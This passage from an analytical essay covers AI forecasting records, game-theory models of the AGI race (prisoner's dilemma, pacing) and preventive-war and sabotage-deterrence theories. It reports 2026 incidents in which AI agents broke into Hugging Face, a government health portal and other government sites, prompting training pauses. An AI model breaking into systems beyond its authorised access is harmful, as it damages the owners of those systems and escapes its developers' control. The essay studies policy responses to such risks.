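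The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Individuals did not beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The group median was much better than the typical individual but did not beat the trend rule. Accuracy on these questions had no clear relation to people's views about catastrophe by 2100, so the scores do not show whose long-range fears deserve more weight. The resolved questions concern benchmarks, energy, carbon capture and weapons, and superforecasters' habit of expecting little change may work better for legislation than it did for benchmarks.

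Since 2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys specialists from industry, universities and policy. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results from 339 experts. The median expert expected that by 2030 AI would use 7% of American electricity and assist with 18% of working hours. Other waves have covered AI research, company valuations and hiring, as in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a wave on when AGI will arrive. Few of these forecasts can be scored yet.

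Readers can easily misinterpret the panel's answers. One question asked panellists to predict how the panel itself would later judge the speed of AI progress, but the institute's report at first presented the answers as ordinary probabilities. The institute corrected the report after readers objected, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*.

Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from many volunteers, has been well calibrated on questions that have closed. In 2020 its median date for AGI was about 2070, and by early 2026 it was about 2033. These dates are 37 years apart, so at least one of them will be off by 18 years or more. The site's AGI questions are also easier to satisfy than many definitions of AGI.

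### Forecasts of laws and state control

Forecasting projects have asked far more questions about what AI will do than about what governments will do, and few of the political questions have closed. One, in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*, asked whether the United States would enact legislation that substantively regulated AI, or authorised such regulation, before 1 January 2026. The crowd's forecast was 1% in December 2025 and, according to the initiative's records, also in August. Congress passed no general AI law before the deadline, so the question should have closed as a "no", giving the crowd's forecast a squared error of 0.01² = 0.0001. This near-perfect score is little evidence of skill, because a law was so unlikely that anyone who assumed Congress would do nothing would have scored about as well.

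In May and June 2026, the expert panel forecast when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 25% chance of this happening by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Those who expected an early restriction cited powers under the EU AI Act due to take effect in August 2026 and Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model. Others thought that voluntary restraint by companies would replace government action.

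On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order did not count towards the forecast question because both models were already out. A historian would probably call it a major step towards state control, but someone relying on the forecast would have been watching for a different event. Political questions can easily miss such events because the question writer has to name one form of control in advance. Asking about several forms would reduce the problem.

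If a qualifying restriction comes before the end of 2028, the median expert forecast of 25% will get a Brier score of 0.56. The 50% forecast for 2030 will score 0.25 whether or not a restriction comes, so we can't use that score alone to judge whether the experts knew anything.

### Weaknesses of AGI forecasting

RAND's 2026 review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, focuses on when AGI will arrive and does not compare national strategies, but its criticisms also apply to political forecasts.

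Forecasts of artificial general intelligence depend heavily on how it is defined. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. In the survey a year earlier, those dates were 2060 and 2164. The review separates three stages that are often confused in such questions, and lawmakers might respond to any of them: a capability exists in a laboratory, people use it in ordinary products, and it changes the economy or the balance of power.

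No forecast of AGI has resolved, so nobody has a track record of forecasting it. Earlier predictions of AI were mostly too vague to score. An analysis of 95 of them found that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from predictions that had already failed. Open Philanthropy found that old long-range forecasts on other subjects were also hard to score, often because the wording was imprecise or the data needed to check them no longer existed.

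The AGI forecasting industry is also small. Single teams or individuals built most of the influential models, and nobody outside has systematically reproduced them. AI companies sometimes pay for the benchmarks used to settle capability questions. OpenAI, for example, funded the mathematics test FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems. The review treats the shift towards earlier dates as a strong signal because it appears in surveys, markets and models. But it also says that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can produce correlated errors. Because forecasters read one another's work, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they worked independently.

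Forecasts can also influence what they predict. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles regularly, became a target for the semiconductor industry, and companies invested to keep up with it. Similarly, a company that sees a forecast giving release restrictions a 50% chance might release its next model sooner, or it might offer safety tests to avert the restrictions, and neither response would show up as an error in the forecast.

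### Conditional forecasts and question trees

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens or if a government adopts a policy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends asking for these because officials cannot tell from an unconditional forecast of 20% whether anything they do would change it. A question tree links several conditional forecasts, connecting a distant outcome to nearer events that people can check. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, 22 people who disagreed about AI looked for the questions closing by 2030 that would change their minds most. The worried group had put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics had put it at 0.12%.

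Suppose the question is whether, by the end of 2032, the United States will have a law that requires safety tests before a company releases a frontier model. The first branch is whether AI causes a disaster by 2031. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives 62% to an AI event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, and one chance in four that such an event, if it comes, comes by 2031. Multiplying these gives about 16%, though multiplying medians is only a rough method. Let the chance of the law be 54% after a disaster and 31% without one. These two figures are invented. The overall chance is then

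0.16 × 0.54 + 0.84 × 0.31 ≈ 0.35.

Rapid AI progress could make disasters more common and, separately, frighten legislators into passing the law. The tree therefore does not show that a disaster itself raises the chance of the law by 23 percentage points. The table divides 1,000 imagined futures to illustrate this.

| AI progress | Disaster by 2031 | Futures | Futures with the law |
|---|---|---|---|
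| Fast | Yes | 140 | 84 |
| Fast | No | 360 | 216 |
| Slow | Yes | 20 | 2 |
| Slow | No | 480 | 48 |

The law passes in 60% of futures when progress is fast and 10% when it is slow, whether or not there is a disaster, so the disaster has no effect. But disasters are more common when progress is fast, so the law passes in 86 of the 160 futures with a disaster (54%) and only 264 of the 840 without one (31%). These conditional odds are correct as predictions, but it would be wrong to read them as estimates of a disaster's effect. To estimate that effect, researchers would need to compare similar places that did and did not suffer an accident. Past cases can provide some of this evidence.

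The panel's political forecasts need the same caution. The median expert expects about two of the ten largest economies to be authoritarian states in 2040, the same number as now. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight will have become authoritarian by then. The difference measures the effect of AI only if worlds with fast and slow AI progress are otherwise alike, and they may not be. Intense rivalry between states, for example, could both speed up AI progress and weaken democracy.

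Conditional forecasts are also hard to score. A forecast of what Congress would do after a disaster can't be scored if no disaster happens by 2031, and on these numbers there is about a five in six chance that none will.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems could make large question trees practical, because they can answer hundreds of linked questions and update the answers every day. In a Metaculus contest in autumn 2023, the combined forecast of 12 language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, did about as well as the human crowd, according to fp21. Two years later an AI system, ManticAI, finished eighth in another Metaculus contest. But most of its human opponents were amateurs, and AI systems gain an advantage just by forecasting early and often. Superforecasters still did better than the best AI systems.

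Those contests predate the strongest models of 2026, so they probably understate what current systems can do. Their overall rankings also do not show how well the systems predict politics. fp21 names scarce data and unpredictable people as the main difficulties for AI in geopolitics. In weather forecasting, where data is plentiful, AI already matches some of the leading models.

A crowd of AI forecasters may also be less varied than it looks. Averaging forecasts improves accuracy because people make different mistakes, but AI systems that share training data may make the same ones. If human forecasters all consult the same few models, their errors will become more alike too.

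Better forecasts will not help if officials ignore them. In one experiment that fp21 describes, forecasters received good advice from an algorithm. Those with national security experience were more likely than the others to disregard it, and their forecasts were less accurate.

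## Mathematical models of the race to AGI

*AI 2027* and many similar accounts assume that rivals will neglect safety because each fears losing. Researchers use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out when that would happen. They write down who is competing, what each competitor can do and how much it values each outcome. They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor would gain by changing only its own. The result depends on the assumptions, so a model cannot prove a race is under way, but it can show what would have to be true for one to start or stop.

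### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

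Taking more precautions therefore slows a team down. A team keeps cutting precautions until the higher chance of winning no longer makes up for the higher chance of a disaster if it wins. When μ is large, ability usually decides the race, so cutting precautions helps a team little. When μ is close to 0, a small cut in safety can put a team ahead of all the others, and in equilibrium the teams take no precautions.

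The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these probabilities of disaster:

| Case | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, full enmity, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, half enmity, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, half enmity, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

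Lower enmity never increases the risk. Adding teams usually increases it, but can reduce it when teams know only their own capability and μ is high. For example, when μ is 4 and enmity is 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five, because a larger field is more likely to include a team strong enough to be careful and still have a good chance of winning.

More information can make the race more dangerous, although the last row of the table shows that full openness is sometimes safer than partial secrecy. A team that does not know even its own ability cannot tell whether cutting corners would change the result, so it is relatively cautious. A team that knows only its own ability takes risks if it is weak, but it wins only if all the others are weak too. When every team knows all the teams' abilities, the best team sets its safety equal to its lead over the runner-up divided by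 *e*. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a leader that is 0.3 ahead accepts a 70% risk of disaster.

This supports Dafoe's suspicion that a shrinking lead makes a race more dangerous, at least when rivals can see one another. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models the competitor that is behind. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, the laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. If the rivals are intensely hostile, a wide gap is more dangerous than a narrow one.

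In *Racing to the Precipice*, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so a state with a lower score can still win. In this model, a race is decisive if a slightly higher score greatly improves the chance of winning. States that discover they are close in a highly decisive race cut safety drastically, so secrecy is safer. Openness is safer when the race is less decisive, because states that discover a wide gap see no point in competing, and those that discover a narrow one have too little to gain from a small lead to take a large risk.

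Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with four historical examples. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Sputnik was a public demonstration by a close rival, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa hid its nuclear programme and built six weapons without setting off a race. Most countries without nuclear weapons know they are far behind and have accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty. These examples make the argument plausible but do not test it, since each illustrates a single combination of secrecy and distance. The missile case also involves a state building more weapons, which is different from engineers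 skipping safety checks.

To apply the result to AGI, we need to estimate how decisive the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest judging this by how certain the competitors sound. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing their results. Once the range had narrowed, the United States spent heavily on the project and put speed ahead of caution. By this measure, executives who announce that AGI is two or three years away make the race look more decisive, whether or not they are right.

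### RAND's two-country game

In Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, the players are two countries, such as the United States and China. Each chooses baseline development or accelerated development, which is faster but gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one country will develop AGI first. It receives *A*, and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same speed, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost, *c*, which stands for dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war. One country's expected payoffs are:

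| Its own choice | Rival chooses baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* |
| Accelerated | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* |

A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) from its better chance of being first. If this gain exceeds *c*, each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. So both accelerate and end up worse off than if both had held back, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* exceeds the gain, the game becomes a coordination game with two stable outcomes, one in which both hold back and one in which both accelerate.

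Mutual acceleration stays stable however large *c* is. Once the rival accelerates, a country suffers *c* whether or not it joins in, so *c* has no effect on its choice. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues more generally that a catastrophe shared by winner and loser cancels out of the decision to race. The assumption that joining in does not change the harm is too strong for some dangers. If the danger is a badly built AGI, the risk depends on whether the careless country or the careful one finishes first.

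In the following illustration, the cost, now called *C*, instead arises only if an accelerated AGI arrives first. The invented figures are *A* = 100, *B* = 40, and an 80% chance of winning for a country that accelerates alone. If both countries hold back, each can expect 70.

| *C* | Payoff for accelerating alone | Payoff for holding back alone | Payoff if both accelerate | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
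| 20 | 72 | 36 | 50 | Both accelerate |
| 40 | 56 | 20 | 30 | Both hold back, or both accelerate |
| 100 | 8 | −28 | −30 | Both hold back |

At *C* = 20, if its rival holds back, a country gets 72 by accelerating and 70 by holding back. If its rival accelerates, it gets 50 by accelerating and 36 by holding back. Both countries therefore accelerate and get 50 each, although each would get 70 if both held back. The dilemma disappears when *C* rises above 22.5, and neither country accelerates when *C* is above 90. With the same figures, RAND's original rule gives a prisoner's dilemma when *c* is below 18 and a coordination game when it is above 18.

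When *C* is between 22.5 and 90, the outcome depends on trust. At *C* = 40, a country does better by holding back only if it thinks its rival is less than about 58% likely to accelerate. At *C* = 30, the threshold falls to 33%. Greater fear of a catastrophe therefore makes cooperation possible even between governments that are quite suspicious of each other.

The important political question is what leaders believe *C* to be. Suppose a catastrophe would be a loss of 1,000 on this scale. Then *C* = 20 means accelerating adds a 2% chance of catastrophe, and *C* = 90 means it adds 9%. The two groups of forecasters in the adversarial collaboration described earlier were much further apart than that on the chance of an existential catastrophe. Their figures are for the total risk, not the risk added by accelerating, but they suggest that informed people could see themselves as playing different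 games. The less worried leader may also decide the outcome for both. If one leader believes *C* is 20 and the other believes it is 40, the first will accelerate whatever the other does, and the second will accelerate too if they understand this.

### Repeated choices

Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that choose again in every round until AGI arrives. If both knew which round would be the last, they would accelerate throughout. Neither would have a reason to hold back in the last round, so promising to do so could not persuade the other to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. But nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so each country can threaten to respond in later rounds if the other accelerates. Under one such threat, called grim trigger, both countries hold back until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good.

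With the earlier figures, RAND's original rule and *c* = 10, a single round is a prisoner's dilemma. In this example, each country earns 5 in a round without AGI if both hold back and 3 if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone earns 6. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, cooperating is worth 115 and cheating 91.5. If the chance is 60%, cooperating is worth 73.3 and cheating 74. Cooperation is easier while AGI seems distant, and may break down just when the danger is greatest. Forecasts and announcements that AGI is near could by themselves weaken an agreement.

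This result depends on two conditions that may not hold. The countries must benefit more from mutual restraint than from mutual acceleration while they wait, but faster development may bring in more revenue from products. Each country must also be able to tell when the other is cheating, or it cannot carry out the threat.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, also starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but in equilibrium the two countries sabotage each other. Root then adds repeated play, preemptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that result from AGI breakthroughs, each of which makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible when he includes dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse or the spread of the technology. Repetition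 is less favorable to cooperation in this model than in the earlier RAND paper, but in both a large enough shared danger can make cooperation possible.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model a race with no finishing line. Two companies choose how fast to develop AI at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at its own steady rate. Each company's profits grow with its own capability and fall with its rival's. When the more capable company gets ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Depending on how high the risk is, the companies will race, may either race or pace themselves, or will pace themselves.

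Suppose that the risk of disaster is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety, that profits would grow by 10% a year if both companies raced, and that safety advances at half of full speed. If both companies kept to the pace of safety, their profits would grow by 5% a year. Racing therefore adds 5 percentage points of growth a year, so the companies are better off slowing down together only if racing also brings a chance of disaster of more than about 5% a year. This threshold is high partly because the companies in the model care only about their own profits. Restraint would be easier to sustain if they also counted deaths and damage outside the company.

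### The models and the companies in 2026

The behaviour of American AI companies since February 2026 allows a rough test of these models. That month Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to what Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts for a leader that can see its rivals' progress, because safety in that model depends on the size of the lead. It also fits a prisoner's dilemma and a coordination game in which Anthropic expected everyone else to race.

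The pauses that summer are harder to reconcile with a prisoner's dilemma. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its own account, *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company, which had found similar incidents, stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. By 25 September OpenAI had announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. The Associated Press article *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) reports that the company will resume only once it is confident it has additional safeguards.

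*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma, where nobody pauses alone because whoever does loses ground to a competitor that continues. It therefore expects them to reduce safety to the minimum they can get away with. The summer's pauses contradict this as a general prediction about companies, but they do not show that the companies were cooperating. A company whose AI breaks into other people's computers may face lawsuits, investigations and lost customers that its rivals do not. In RAND's game with the figures above, a country would hold back whatever its rival did if accelerating brought it a private loss of more than 18, but no shared loss could have that effect. The August pauses were also short and covered only some of the work, so the companies lost little ground in the race. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week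 after its largest run resumed.

The companies' rivals kept going. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, five days after news of OpenAI's broader pause. This fits an ordinary race, but it also fits the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, in which a company that is behind goes at full speed while the leader waits for it or for safety to catch up. To tell the two apart, we would have to see what the companies do when they are level and only a little ahead of what safety research can handle. If they are pacing, both should pause then. Level companies that are already far ahead of safety would race in either case.

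The public statements of September look more like a coordination game. On 12 September Dario Amodei called for the industry to pace the frontier, which means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. He proposed outside evaluators embedded in the companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the necessary tools. According to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (ANI, 2026), Anthropic committed on its own only to the evaluators, and Altman promised to match that commitment.

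In a coordination game, each company is willing to slow down if the others do, so a public promise can help them settle on the better outcome. In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise that is not binding changes nothing. Anthropic released a stronger model ten days after Amodei's call, which is a reason to treat his words cautiously. Not everyone joined in. *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a model. If one capable company stays out of an agreement, the others have a reason to abandon it.

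Embedded evaluators could do more than the promises. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing becomes harder when companies can hide new capabilities for a time, because a company that cheats can build a bigger lead before anyone responds. Evaluators who saw unreleased models could shorten that delay. Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes races more dangerous, since knowing a rival's strength may tempt a team to cut corners, but they studied a single race in which nobody could respond to what a rival did. Where companies can respond to one another over time, information also lets them detect cheating.

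Anthropic moved in seven months from refusing to pause without a lead to calling for everyone to slow down. One simple explanation, based on RAND's model, is that the summer's incidents raised the company's estimate of the shared harm and turned a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. Another is that a company that is ahead may favour a slowdown because it preserves its position, and critics have warned that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. A company whose real motive is fear of a catastrophe should be willing to accept limits that would still bind it if it fell behind.

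The evidence on governments points towards racing. President Trump said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Three days later he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors that does not cover the speed of development. A slowdown by American companies would therefore not show that the American government was ready to slow down together with China.

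### Limits of the models

The models treat a state as one actor with one set of preferences, whereas a real government contains people who disagree about both the prize and the danger. They also assume that players calculate their best move. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of anonymous volunteers played rival companies for about ten rounds and chose safe or unsafe development in each. Falling behind made players more likely to choose unsafe development. This agrees with the models in which weak competitors take the most risks and fits less well with those in which a competitor who is behind holds back. Volunteers playing for small stakes may be a poor guide to chief executives or presidents, who have advisers and far more to lose.

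The payoffs are also assumptions, and small changes in them can produce a different game. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay posted online, shows this with nuclear weapons. If building a bomb lowers a country's payoff by 1 and having the only one lets it take 2 from its rival, building is a prisoner's dilemma. But when both sides have bombs and would retaliate, the decision to use them is closer to a stag hunt, a game in which mutual restraint is stable and gives both sides their best outcome. An analyst who asks whether "the AI race" is a prisoner's dilemma therefore has to specify the decision, because the answer may differ for training a model, releasing it and giving it to the army.

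Most of these models also treat the arrival of AGI as a single event. Abraham and colleagues assume that AGI is a sudden break with earlier AI and that exactly one country reaches it first, though they acknowledge that a lagging developer might benefit from the leader's work. The assumption matters because the pressure to race comes from the gap between *A* and *B*. If the second country has time to catch up, as the Center for a New American Security's argument suggests, *B* may be nearly as large as *A*. With *B* at 90 instead of 40 and the other figures unchanged, any shared cost above 3 would make mutual restraint stable under RAND's rule.

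## Theories of preventive attack and arms control

In most models of the race to AGI, a country can only speed up or hold back. A country that expects to lose the race could also attack its rival while it still has a good chance of winning a war. Political scientists have a well-developed theory of when countries launch such attacks, and a related theory of why they rarely agree to limit their weapons.

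### The bargaining theory of war

The political scientist James Fearon gave the standard account of why states fight in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things that both sides value, so some peaceful division should leave both better off than fighting. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, the first would win a war 60% of the time, and fighting would do damage worth 10 to each. The first state can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from war, and the second 40 − 10 = 30. Any deal that gives the first state between 50 and 70, and the second the rest, is better for both.

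Fearon gave three reasons why rational leaders can fail to find such a deal. Sometimes each side knows its own strength better than its rival does and has a reason to exaggerate it. More rarely, the two sides cannot divide the prize. They can also face a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side will later have the power and the motive to break it.

An approaching AGI could create a commitment problem. In an invented example, two equally strong states have 10 to share before one of them reaches AGI and 90 afterwards. Each side loses 5 in a war at any time, and the winner takes everything from then on. If the lagging state attacks now, it can expect 0.5 × 100 − 5 = 45. If it waits until its rival has AGI, its chance of winning falls to 20%, and a war would bring it only 0.2 × 90 − 5 = 13. The rival would not have to offer it more than that. Even if the rival gives up all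 10 before AGI arrives, the lagging state gets only 23 by waiting, so it attacks. Both states would prefer an even split of 50 each, but nothing would make the rival honour that split once it had AGI.

This conclusion holds only if AGI shifts power enough. With these figures, the lagging state does better by attacking only if its later chance of winning falls below about 44%. The time left before AGI also matters, because it limits what the rival can offer as compensation. If 30 of the 100 were available before AGI, the later chance would have to fall below 29%. The losses from war must also be small enough. If each side lost more than 40 by fighting, the lagging state in the original example would do better to wait, even if its rival then took everything.

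A preventive attack makes sense only if it would stop the rival or delay it for a long time, the attacker knows in time that the rival is close, and the attacker has no better way of keeping up. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller of RAND points out that China might choose to be a "fast follower", letting the United States reach AGI first, then obtaining the results through espionage and trying to put them to better use. In that case, a Chinese attack on American laboratories would destroy the research that China hoped to copy. Mueller adds that a state that already had AGI might also attack, to keep its advantage.

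### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known proposal for managing this danger is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Meta's current chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang. The paper argues that if a state approached a monopoly on superintelligence, rival great powers would disable its project, either by secretly degrading training runs or, in the extreme, by physically damaging the infrastructure. It argues that because every state would expect this, none would try for a monopoly. The paper calls this result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It combines MAIM with efforts to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading and to stay competitive. If MAIM worked, it would remove the commitment problem by preventing the shift in power that causes it.

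Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, raises several objections, drawing on earlier work with two RAND colleagues. He does not find the threat credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Progress towards superintelligence will probably consist of many small steps, none of which obviously calls for an attack. Intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be reliable enough to justify starting a war. A state that reached superintelligence before anyone struck could also block the strike. Each side would grow more suspicious of the other, and a misreading could start the war that the doctrine was supposed to prevent.

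Mazarr's point about the number of targets is a strong objection to a plan to destroy a whole industry, but a weaker one to the covert sabotage of a single training run. A developer whose run is covertly sabotaged may blame its own engineers, and a government that does not know it has been attacked learns nothing about what its rival will tolerate. If the saboteur takes responsibility, it invites retaliation. Mueller points out that retaliation in kind may not deter a state that is losing the race, because that state might willingly accept damage to its own AI sector in exchange for greater damage to the leader's.

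The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also misleading. Mazarr notes that during the Cold War both sides could retaliate after absorbing an attack, so neither could gain by striking first. MAIM would instead require both sides to stay ready to strike first.

So far neither the United States nor China has openly attacked the other's AI projects, but this is weak evidence that deterrence works, because governments have little reason to attack if they see no point of no return approaching. Mazarr reports that American officials believe they are ahead and can stay there, while most accounts of Chinese experts' views describe a gradual competition in which applying AI matters as much as having the best model.

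Mazarr proposes an alternative that he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI development, and would coordinate on dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Each would also invest in intelligence about the other's progress and keep up its own research to avoid falling decisively behind. The most important part is resilience, which involves dispersing and hardening data centres, improving cybersecurity, and preparing society to keep functioning during disruption. Frelinger and Mueller likewise want a more resilient AI industry, along with new defences against weapons a rival develops using AI.

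A promise not to attack is subject to the commitment problem, and Mazarr concedes that promises alone would not be enough. Resilience is more convincing because it lowers the chance that an attack succeeds, whether or not the two sides trust each other. Building it could still be dangerous, because a state that sees its rival moving data centres underground may conclude that it must attack soon or lose the chance. Hardening is therefore safest if it begins before either side thinks AGI is close.

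### Four accounts of the danger

The Perry World House volume contains conflicting views on what would make the transition dangerous. In his chapter, Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to give any state a large enough military advantage over a nuclear power to justify preventive attacks. To escape nuclear retaliation, a state with AGI would need either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at about the same time, through thousands of steps that nobody could test under real conditions. The threatened state could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or smuggle bombs past a missile shield. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. If AGI leaves this kind of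 security intact, a lagging nuclear state keeps much of its bargaining power, which makes the commitment problem less severe.

Fearon makes a strong case about the conquest of nuclear-armed states, but leaders may fight over less than conquest. He accepts that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan, and that a state able to secure its own networks while disabling an enemy's command systems could gain a large conventional advantage, at least briefly. A government that felt safe from invasion might therefore still consider a preventive attack because it expected to lose an ally or a disputed territory.

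Sarah Kreps argues that the danger lies in the period before AGI. Her chapter builds on Robert Jervis's security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe, especially when they cannot tell defensive measures from offensive ones. AI makes this worse because much of the progress is hidden in code, data and private computing clusters. Kreps compares this period with 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She concludes that a faster and more open path to AGI could be safer than a long, opaque one, and that AGI could then help leaders foresee how a crisis might escalate.

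Her argument depends more on openness than on speed. She assumes that governments can observe training scale, test results and other signs of progress, but acknowledges that a state that reveals its progress while its rival conceals its own may put itself at a disadvantage. A fast, secret race would give governments less time to correct mistakes about each other. The nuclear comparison is also ambiguous, because during the 1960s both superpowers built forces that could survive a first strike, and those forces may explain the calmer years that followed better than improved information does. In his chapter, Fearon raises a further doubt, arguing that no AI could reliably predict something as complex as whether a war will break out, and that leaders would have no relevant test data to tell a good forecast from a misleading one.

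Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, thinks the speed of AI development is itself dangerous. He predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people, unless someone makes a serious effort to prevent it. He argues that competition at this pace leads companies to neglect safety. As evidence, he notes that outside testers now typically get a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months. He expects the same pressure to affect armies, whose automated systems could escalate a clash before any human understood it, and governments, which might strike for fear that a rival was about to neutralise their nuclear weapons.

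Events in 2026 fit the first part of this argument better than the second. The break-in at Hugging Face involved nearly 700 agents, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. These incidents show that companies did not fully control their systems, but do not prove that haste was the cause. Neither led to a military confrontation. For AI competition to lead to a preemptive war in the way Brundage describes, leaders would also have to fear for their nuclear deterrent, and Fearon gives good reasons to think this fear would be mistaken.

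Leaders can still act on mistaken fears, which is the main point of Mueller's chapter. They attack only if they believe that they have something to gain and that force will work, so Mueller thinks their beliefs about AGI matter more than its actual capabilities. War could therefore remain possible even if Fearon is right about the technology. But researchers can explain almost any decision afterwards by inferring beliefs that would have led to it. To predict decisions, they would have to establish leaders' beliefs in advance from internal documents, budgets or consistent public statements.

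The public evidence suggests that the American and Chinese governments currently see the race differently. President Trump said on 20 November 2026 that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). "SI", for superintelligence, is his administration's name for AI. If Mazarr's account of Chinese views is right, the United States, which is ahead, treats the race as winner-takes-all, while China mostly does not. This is less dangerous than the reverse, because in Fearon's theory the state that expects to become weaker has the motive to attack. American officials could increase the danger if they persuaded Beijing that the race is winner-takes-all.

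### Why arms control is rare

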